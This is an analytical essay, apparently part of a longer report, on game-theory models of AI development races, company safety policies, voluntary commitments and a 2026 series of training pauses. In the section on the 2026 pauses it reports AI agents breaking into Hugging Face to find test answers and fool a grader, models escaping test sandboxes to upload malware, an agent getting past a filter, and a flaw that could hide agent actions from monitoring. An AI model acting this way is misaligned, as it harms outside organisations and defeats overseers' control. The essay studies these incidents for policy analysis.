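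### The prize and the chance of disaster

The full model adds a prize for finishing first, which the developers share if they tie. It also adds a chance that a developer who never takes precautions will suffer a disaster and lose all its earnings. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers each average 51 per round, with 50 coming from half the prize and 1 from the market. A safe developer with an unsafe rival averages 0.6, because the rival takes the whole prize.

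Without disasters, an unsafe developer would average 152.4 per round against a safe rival and 77 against another unsafe one. These figures are high partly because it finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe one takes. If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, it keeps an average of 40 per cent of these amounts. The gain from cutting safety is what it keeps minus what it would have earned by being safe.

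| Chance of disaster | Gain if the rival is safe | Gain if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.2 | 68.7 |
| 33% | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| 60% | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| 70% | −5.3 | 22.5 |
| 80% | −20.5 | 14.8 |

A rival's caution makes cutting safety more tempting when the chance of disaster is below about one-third, and less tempting when it is higher. At low risk, a developer that cuts safety against a safe rival can expect to win the whole prize quickly instead of half slowly. At high risk, the possible loss matters more. A developer could lose an income of 51 if both sides are safe, but almost nothing if its rival is already racing.

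The race is a prisoner's dilemma between about one-third and two-thirds, and an assurance game above about two-thirds. The assurance game range is the only range where fear alone explains why a developer cuts safety.

For this speed, Han and colleagues found that when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would do better by being safe. In part of that range, developers face an assurance game, where they may trust each other too little to be safe. If the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, a developer should take precautions only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, that threshold falls to about 42 per cent.

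These risks are enormous, and a company that saw a one-in-three chance of its next system ruining it might not build the system at all. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a developer gains about 94 by cutting safety if its rival is safe and 73 if its rival is unsafe, so cheating is most tempting when everyone is cautious. At that level of risk, reckless development is even the better outcome for everyone in the model, because the model counts only the developers' earnings. Counting harm to the public could make caution the better outcome, but it would not change either developer's incentives.

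In a long race, steady income counts for more, and developers who are safe, or who copy their rival's last move, often do better than reckless ones. But Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that copying the rival doesn't improve safety in a short race. A developer that ignores safety from the start can win the prize before its rival's response does it much harm. Fearon's condition for repeated games has the same implication.

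More developers also make the problem worse. As the number grows, so does the chance that at least one will ignore safety and win.

### Promises with and without a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can agree beforehand to take precautions in every round. The agreement holds only if both accept it. A developer that refuses can skip precautions without being punished. A developer that agrees and then cheats is slowed down, either by an outside institution or by its partner, who also loses some speed by punishing it.

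The payoffs above show why a false promise is attractive when there is no penalty for breaking it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 60 per cent and a developer faces a partner that will be safe only under an agreement. If the developer openly refuses, both race and it gets 30.8 per round. If it agrees and keeps its word, it gets 51. If it agrees and cheats, it gets 61, because its partner stays cautious while it races. These figures ignore any small cost of making the agreement.

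An effective penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its partner's only from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat becomes the slower of the two. Han and colleagues found that commitments backed by such penalties reduced unsafe behaviour where developers faced a dilemma, and left them free to race where racing is beneficial in the model. But if punishing reduces the partner's speed from 1 to 0, the partner stops while the cheat still moves slowly towards the prize. Some cheats survived in the simulations under those conditions.

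The title can mislead, because developers choose whether to make these commitments but are bound by them once they do. The paper suggests legal contracts as one way to enforce them. The result supports penalties that developers accept in advance, and gives little reason to trust promises without such penalties.

It is also unclear how one AI company could slow another by two-thirds. Han and colleagues mention refusing to collaborate and reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press. Either could hurt a company, but one with its own researchers, computers and customers may not need much help from rivals. Han and colleagues also consider rewarding safe developers, for example with shared knowledge or staff. Under some conditions, this improved safety without discouraging useful innovation.

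### How many teams are racing and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) tre
ats safety as a matter of degree. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as winning.

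If the teams know one another's skill, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the limit is only 0.2, because at any higher level the second team could overtake the leader by abandoning safety. With an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, because the second team would rather see a fairly safe rival win than take the large risk needed to overtake it.

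The paper found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, because a team can cut safety in response to a close race only if it knows the race is close.

This complicates the advice to reassure fearful rivals with more openness. Rivals may feel less pressure to race if they see that a competitor is running its safety tests, but more if they learn that it is two weeks from finishing its model. It is hard to share only the reassuring information, because an inspector who confirms that a company has stopped training a model also reveals something about the company's progress.

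### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some company policies already account for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. For example, OpenAI's policy has a clause on competitors' releases, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in its February 2026 policy.

A critic can read such policies as escape clauses. The company that wants to relax its standards also decides whether a rival's standards are worse, and in a competitive industry it can usually find a rival that seems careless. In an assurance game, where each company needs confidence that the others will cooperate, the clause may also weaken that confidence.

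The policies can also be honest conditional cooperation, like that of the experimental subjects who gave more when others did. If a company would lower its standards after being overtaken, it is honest to say so. The warning may even deter a rival from cutting safety, because the rival's advantage would last only until others responded. But this deterrence is weakest in a short race, when a company would also feel the most pressure to use the clause.

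OpenAI's clause fits this more generous reading fairly well, because its trigger is a release that outsiders can observe, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any change. Anthropic's reasoning depended more on a general judgment about what other developers would do, and outsiders would find it harder to tell when that judgment had stopped being true. Genuine conditional cooperators also raise their standards when others do, so the best evidence would be a company that became stricter after its rivals did.

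Even an honest clause makes a norm depend heavily on its least careful member. Suppose a company may relax its standards if any of nine rivals releases a dangerous system without safeguards, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 37 per cent. If the other companies have similar clauses, one careless release could free all of them from their promises.

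The same difficulty affects promises to slow down only if everyone else does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic made one in June 2026 and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse. That may be too harsh, since a company that wants a joint slowdown but fears slowing down alone could make the same promise. The promise would be easier to believe if it took effect once a few named competitors joined.

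### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 partly test these models, because leading developers slowed down several times while others kept working. Most of these slowdowns followed accidents.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software vulnerabilities. The model's agents, copies that carry out tasks on their own, communicated through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the agents expected to find the test answers there, and then tried to fool the automated grader. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety.

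Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes. A configuration error had let its models reach real servers and upload malicious software to a public library. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability, froze some training environments and suspended non-essential training.

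OpenAI's next pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter and contacted a public chatbot outside its test environment. 北京商报 says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and that staff received it three minutes later. On the 25th, the company announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the decision to agents that had probed government websites. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

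OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and then fixed the flaws they found.

| Step in 2026 | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training (August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
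| Anthropic freezes some training environments (August) | Its own models' escapes during tests |
| Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators (September) | The Hugging Face attack and faster progress in AI |
| OpenAI promises to match that access (September) | Anthropic's promise |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | Further misconduct by its agents |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | No incident, according to Anthropic |

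Incidents can change a developer's incentives without any norm. In Han and colleagues' model, if an accident leads a developer to raise its estimate of the chance of disaster from 60 to 70 per cent, its gain from cutting safety when its rival develops safely falls from 10 to −5.3. An escaped agent can also damage the developer's own systems and bring lawsuits, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, just as chemical companies have to prevent explosions.

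But in the same model, a developer with an unsafe rival would still gain 22.5 by carrying on. OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors to do so, so fear of losing the race didn't override everything else. The pause was short, though, and companies that are months apart can usually lose a week or two without much harm. A six-month pause would be much stronger evidence that a developer will accept a serious disadvantage.

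The disclosures are in some ways more surprising than the pauses. According to 北京商报, two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In both cases, outsiders seem to have been unlikely to discover the problem themselves. A company interested only in the race might have kept quiet, although it would have risked leaks from its own staff.

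### The call to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents could do. He thought a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

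Amodei did not propose to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with ongoing access like that of employees
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible

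Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

This exchange is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's restraint leading to another's. It concerned access for evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its research. Access could still make later promises more believable, since evaluators can check whether a company does what it says. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't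 verified this.

An evaluator also has to be independent. The American Conservative says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with that much money at stake might hesitate to report a serious breach, though hiding one would also risk its reputation.

The agreement did not include the whole industry. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among major laboratories but noted that other forces still favoured acceleration. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also dissented. He has a commercial interest in continued training because his company sells the chips that developers use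 for it. Zuckerberg's position is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because a company can delay a dangerous product for its own reasons without accepting a common rule. But if Meta kept its usual pace while others slowed down, it would gain from their caution whatever its motives.

### Anthropic's delay in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning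 how well the model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will accept a competitive disadvantage without being forced to by an accident of its own. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be about half its lead. But the summer's incidents may have influenced the decision, since Amodei had asked companies to learn from one another's failures.

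Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so outsiders can't confirm that it moved. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blog accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. It is less convinced that the delay was costly, since Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

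Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. A company under pressure could count borderline work as safety research, much as chemical companies could meet Responsible Care's vague requirements with trivial changes.

OpenAI published its own proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It said that it had to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow, and that its September pause had hurt it competitively. A company in an assurance game would describe its position this way, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to do the same, so OpenAI's later conduct will be better evidence than its explanation.

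Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the rewards in Han and colleagues' model. If skilled staff prefer careful employers, being careful slows a company less and may even speed it up.

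Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. On that view, a company could have much of the same good influence from second place. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives thezvi's objection some support, because a strong competitor close behind the leader reduces how much safety the leader can maintain. It also gives Amodei some support, because a careful company can take more precautions when it has a long lead.

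The American Conservative objects instead that pacing would create a cartel protecting Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors. This is more convincing for legal limits than for voluntary ones. A law could impose costs that small developers can't afford, but if large companies slow down by choice, newcomers gain from their restraint, just as the whaling captain outside the quota gains when others limit their catch.

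For the same reason, a voluntary slowdown can last only about as long as its members' lead over outsiders. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Such a pause could reassure a government that also feared the race, but one that simply wanted to win would use the time to catch up.

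## How voluntary AI commitments have been kept

A company that pauses its own training decides alone when to stop and restart. AI developers have also made joint promises, usually at a government's invitation, which are more like the treaties and industry codes discussed earlier. The oldest of these promises dates from 2023, so researchers have had time to compare what companies promised with what they say they have done.

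### Four joint commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing reports on what the models can and can't safely do, and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody set up a way to monitor these promises.

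At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would find intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. This promise goes further than the 2023 commitments, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

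The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is mostly about supervision inside companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have independent directors oversee the results. The accord calls these four steps "layers of controls and audits" (Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). Microsoft and Amazon had joined both earlier commitments but did not sign this one, even though Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

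The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are the least specific of the four. Two of the ten principles are that AI "must serve human beings and the environment" and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic dialogue, then arranged confidential talks and published the principles.

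| Commitment | Companies | Main promises | Deadline | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect weights, report abilities and limits | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if safeguards fall short | February 2025 for the framework | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 | Auditors that each company hires |
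| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No published list | Ten broad principles | None | None |

News reports differ on how firmly companies accepted the Dumfries principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the companies signatories, and LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* says leading firms agreed the principles. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, says only that company representatives were "on hand" for the publication.

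The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) supports the more cautious wording. It says that people from organizations including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped develop the principles, but it doesn't mention signatures. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles in the same announcement, which is a public endorsement by OpenAI. It's less clear what the other companies endorsed.

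A company can lose its reputation for keeping promises only if others agree that it made one. If campaigners accuse Amazon of breaking the principles, Amazon could reply that it only took part in the discussions. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that the principles still have some value because journalists and regulators can quote them back at the companies. Parts of the text are specific enough for that, such as the statement that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most important decisions about their health or education.

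The principles leave addressing the largest dangers to governments. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) cites a passage saying that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement. The National quotes another passage, which says that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A company could accept that statement and still dispute its share of responsibility for any particular harm.

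### The accord's first deadlines

The White House accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026, officials met the six companies and announced some. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place.) According to the White House statement, which CNA reported, the companies agreed to the following steps:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls
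- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls
- also by 31 January, "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord

The wording on the board committee is the weakest, because a company that misses the date can say it aimed to meet it. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord itself nonbinding, so the deadlines can make the companies' promises more precise but don't give them legal force.

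Outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it's much harder for them to see whether the auditor has access to everything it needs. The accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the companies decide what the controls are intended to do. An auditor might therefore find that a weak control works as designed. The chemical industry's certification programme had the same limitation.

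The accord also requires more of some companies than of others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to give outside evaluators access, so hiring an auditor by the end of December requires little they hadn't planned. Meta, xAI and Nvidia had made no such joint promise. If all six companies meet the deadline, compliance by these three will be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

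Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but until those standards exist, good reports from different companies' auditors may not mean the same thing.

### How researchers scored the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues examined whether sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments of 2023. They used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it offers rewards to people who find security flaws. They then looked for evidence on each question for every company.

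The researchers accepted only information that a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. An AI search tool helped them find documents, but people reviewed the documents and awarded the scores. A company received one point if the evidence was sufficient and zero otherwise.

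The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (4 points). The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent over three questions and eleven of them scored zero. They averaged about 57 per cent on the other 27 questions.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. They acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards against theft. They still think companies could reveal more without harming their security or their business.

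Scores based on what companies publish measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Suppose ten companies all have programmes to detect disloyal employees, but only three describe them publicly. If a company earns a point for publishing a description, the average score is 30 per cent. If four more companies publish one, the average rises to 70 per cent, although no company has changed its protections. A company could also earn the point by describing a programme that barely functions.

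Some questions also suit certain companies badly. Meta received zero for protecting weights, but it publicly released the weights of its main models at the time, so there was little to steal. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about companies that mostly use other developers' models, and recommend that future commitments distinguish between kinds of company.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise had any effect. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, and published an account of the results, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such things. Downs and colleagues made the same objection to counting compliance with treaties. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. This would help, although companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate the change.

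### Frameworks and safety indexes

One of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. METR, an AI safety organisation that tracks these frameworks, counted twelve companies with one in 2025, all of them among the twenty that had accepted the commitments. The eight without one included Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China.

The Paris summit deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the summit. They might have published them eventually anyway, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. xAI published only a draft that month and said it would revise it within three months. It published the final version in August, about three months late.

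Besides publishing a framework, the companies promised in Seoul to stop if a model crossed a threshold and they couldn't make it safe enough. This promise is hard to test because outsiders seldom hear about a model that a company decides not to build. OpenAI may have kept the promise when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it isn't clear that the Seoul commitments played any part in that decision. A company whose own policy lets it relax its standards when rivals are less careful has arguably weakened the promise already.

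The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It gave a D to xAI, Meta, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a D− to Alibaba Cloud. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people.

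DeepSeek and Alibaba never accepted the Seoul commitments, but their grades were about as low as those of three companies that had. The public could therefore learn little about a company in the lower half of the table from whether it had signed. The experts relied mainly on public documents and on a survey that companies could decline to answer, so the grades also depend heavily on how much each company disclosed. The institute that chose the experts thinks companies are moving much too fast, and a panel chosen by an organisation with a different view might grade them less harshly.

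The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, explicitly measures disclosure. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in December 2025. The researchers had changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. IBM scored highest, with 95, yet it had no safety framework on METR's list, and Wang and colleagues gave it zero for protecting model weights. A company can be unusually open about how it builds its models, as IBM was, without setting thresholds for dangerous ones.

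### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over whether a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's late publication of a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without one.

In early April, a Google product director told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it became generally available. The public could use the model in the meantime.

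Google published a short model card on 16 April, which critics said lacked detail, particularly on tests for dangerous abilities. It published a longer document on 28 April, almost five weeks after releasing the model. This document reported that the model was significantly better at hacking than earlier models but had not reached the level considered dangerous under Google's framework.

In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, organised the letter. The signatories objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say clearly which outside bodies had tested the model, and they thought this set a dangerous precedent.

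Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. But it told *Time* magazine that it had given the institute access to this model only after releasing it. If so, the institute's tests couldn't have influenced the decision to release.

The text of the commitments doesn't settle whether Google kept them. Companies promised to be open about how they assess risks and to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved "if at all", but they can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial secrets. The commitments set no date for publishing the results of tests on a particular model, so Google can say that it did publish them and that nothing required it to do so on the day of release.

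The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promise. A safety report can't help people decide whether to trust a model they have already been using for a month. The word "experimental" is also a poor basis for an exception, because the developer decides when to apply it and how long to keep it. Still, it is easier to argue that Google failed to serve the promise's purpose than that it broke the promise's terms.

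In the ten-company formula, the chance of detection was as high as it could be, because everyone could see that the model card was missing. Writing a report also costs little compared with training a model. Google still released the model without one, which suggests that it expected the penalty to be small, though it may have just been in a hurry. Google received bad publicity but no other obvious punishment.

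Other companies also skipped or delayed safety reports that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying that the model was not at the frontier, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. They may have done this because Google was not penalized for its delay, or all three companies may have been responding to the same commercial pressure. Google, at least, did not make the delays permanent. It launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a report on dangerous abilities that same month.

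### Whether more signatories meant better conduct

If a code weakens as it spreads, later signatories should do worse than early ones, and the 2023 commitments fit this pattern. The six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all among the first seven companies to sign. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest. None of the nine companies that signed after July 2023 scored any points for protecting model weights.

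The first seven companies to sign took all of the top six places. If scores had nothing to do with the date of signing, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. But the date may not be the cause. The White House began with the leading developers, which had larger safety teams and more reason to publish research. Apple also had only five months to act before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, compared with seventeen for the first group.

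Inflection, a start-up, was an exception among the first seven companies to sign, finishing outside the top six and scoring zero for protecting model weights. Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, leaving few people to carry out its promises. Its poor result suggests that resources mattered more than how early a company signed.

The Seoul commitments show no clear difference between early and late signatories. By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, compared with two of the four that joined later, but four companies are far too few to support a conclusion. Utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early had lower emissions, and that sample was larger, but self-selection is a problem in both comparisons.

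Comparing different promises may be more useful, because companies will probably keep a promise more reliably when others can see whether they keep it and when it puts little burden on them.

| | Others can see it | Others can't easily see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Publishing a safety framework: 12 of 20 companies | Limiting which employees can reach model weights: mostly unknown |
| **Costly** | Delaying a model: several cases in 2026, mostly after accidents | Reserving computing power for safety research: one reported failure |

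The reported failure concerns a separate promise by OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Like the Soviet germ programme, the shortfall became known mainly through former insiders.

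This case suggests that companies are more likely to neglect a promise that is both expensive and hard to check. But we know about it only because employees talked, and companies may have kept other such promises without anyone writing about them. Promises that are easy to check don't follow a simple pattern either. Eight companies failed to publish a framework although it would have cost them little, and Google was late with a document that it could easily afford to produce.

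Low scores for hidden duties are also hard to interpret. Protecting weights well is demanding, since it may mean slowing down researchers and defending against foreign intelligence services. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their protections. The average score of 17 per cent could therefore reflect poor security, silence about good security, or both.

None of this shows what would have happened if fewer companies had signed. Almost every leading American developer joined the 2023 commitments at the same time, so there is no similar group of non-members to compare them with. Their models, revenues and legal duties also changed greatly in the following years. A better test would need companies that joined at different times for reasons unrelated to safety, and inspectors who could look inside them. The auditors under the 2026 accord will at least inspect the companies from the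 inside, but it would help if they published their findings and asked all six companies the same questions.

On present evidence, additional signatories don't seem to have improved the conduct of existing members much, and there is no good sign that they made it worse. The companies that joined later mostly lowered the average score, which could happen without any company changing what it did.

### How AI differs from chemical and biological weapons

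Proposals to restrain AI often use the weapons bans as a model. The bans have a much longer history than the AI commitments, but the incentives differ in ways that affect how much of that history applies to AI.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of parties** | 193 states | About 190 states | A few leading companies, with others months behind |
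| **What outsiders can see** | Declared stocks and large attacks | Little, because illegal plants resemble legal ones | Releases, but little of the training, testing and security |
| **Private profit from a breach** | Usually small | Usually small | Potentially very large |
| **Peaceful uses** | Many of the ingredients | Most of the equipment and research | Nearly all of the technology |
| **Who suffers from a breach** | Mainly an opponent's soldiers and civilians | Opponents, and possibly the attacker's own side | The public, other companies and sometimes the developer |

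The small number of leading developers should make a voluntary norm easier to sustain. Six companies can watch one another more closely than 190 governments can, and each is less able to leave punishment to others. But with only six, each company's restraint may also leave a lot of business for the others. The companies also don't control who enters the industry, whereas new states seldom appear.

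Private profit is probably the most important difference between AI commitments and the biological weapons treaty. Most governments gave up germ weapons they didn't much want, and no government had customers waiting for them. An AI company that holds back a model gives up something it could sell immediately, and its investors and employees may object. In the formula, both the saved cost *a* and the advantage over each careful rival *r* are likely to be larger for an AI company than for most of the treaty's members.

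Profit also gives outsiders some influence that they lacked over the Soviet programme. Customers can leave a careless company, insurers can charge it more, and skilled employees can join a competitor. This only helps if they learn about the carelessness and mind it enough to act. A bank that buys an AI model cares a great deal about whether it leaks the bank's data, but may care less about whether it could help a stranger design a virus.

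The weapons treaties could ban chemical and biological weapons while allowing peaceful chemistry and biology. Harmful and peaceful uses are harder to separate in an AI model, because a system that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. Companies therefore mostly commit to taking precautions with products they remain free to sell. Shelton's project on non-binding rules between states found that governments kept prohibitions better than duties to act. If this also applies to companies, AI commitments start at a disadvantage. A skipped safety test is harder to detect than poison gas on a battlefield.

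Breaches of AI commitments are also closer to pollution than to gas warfare in how others can respond. Gas was most tempting against people who couldn't retaliate in kind, and most victims of an AI accident can't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a company that had no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face could complain or go to court, but it had no similar weapon to threaten in return. Rival developers can respond by dropping their own precautions, but this punishes the public along with the offender.

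An agent that escapes from a test can also harm its own developer, so developers have a selfish reason to contain agents. They have much weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls entirely on strangers, such as a dangerous virus that someone makes with a model's help. Voluntary commitments are therefore likely to work better for containing agents than for preventing misuse by customers.

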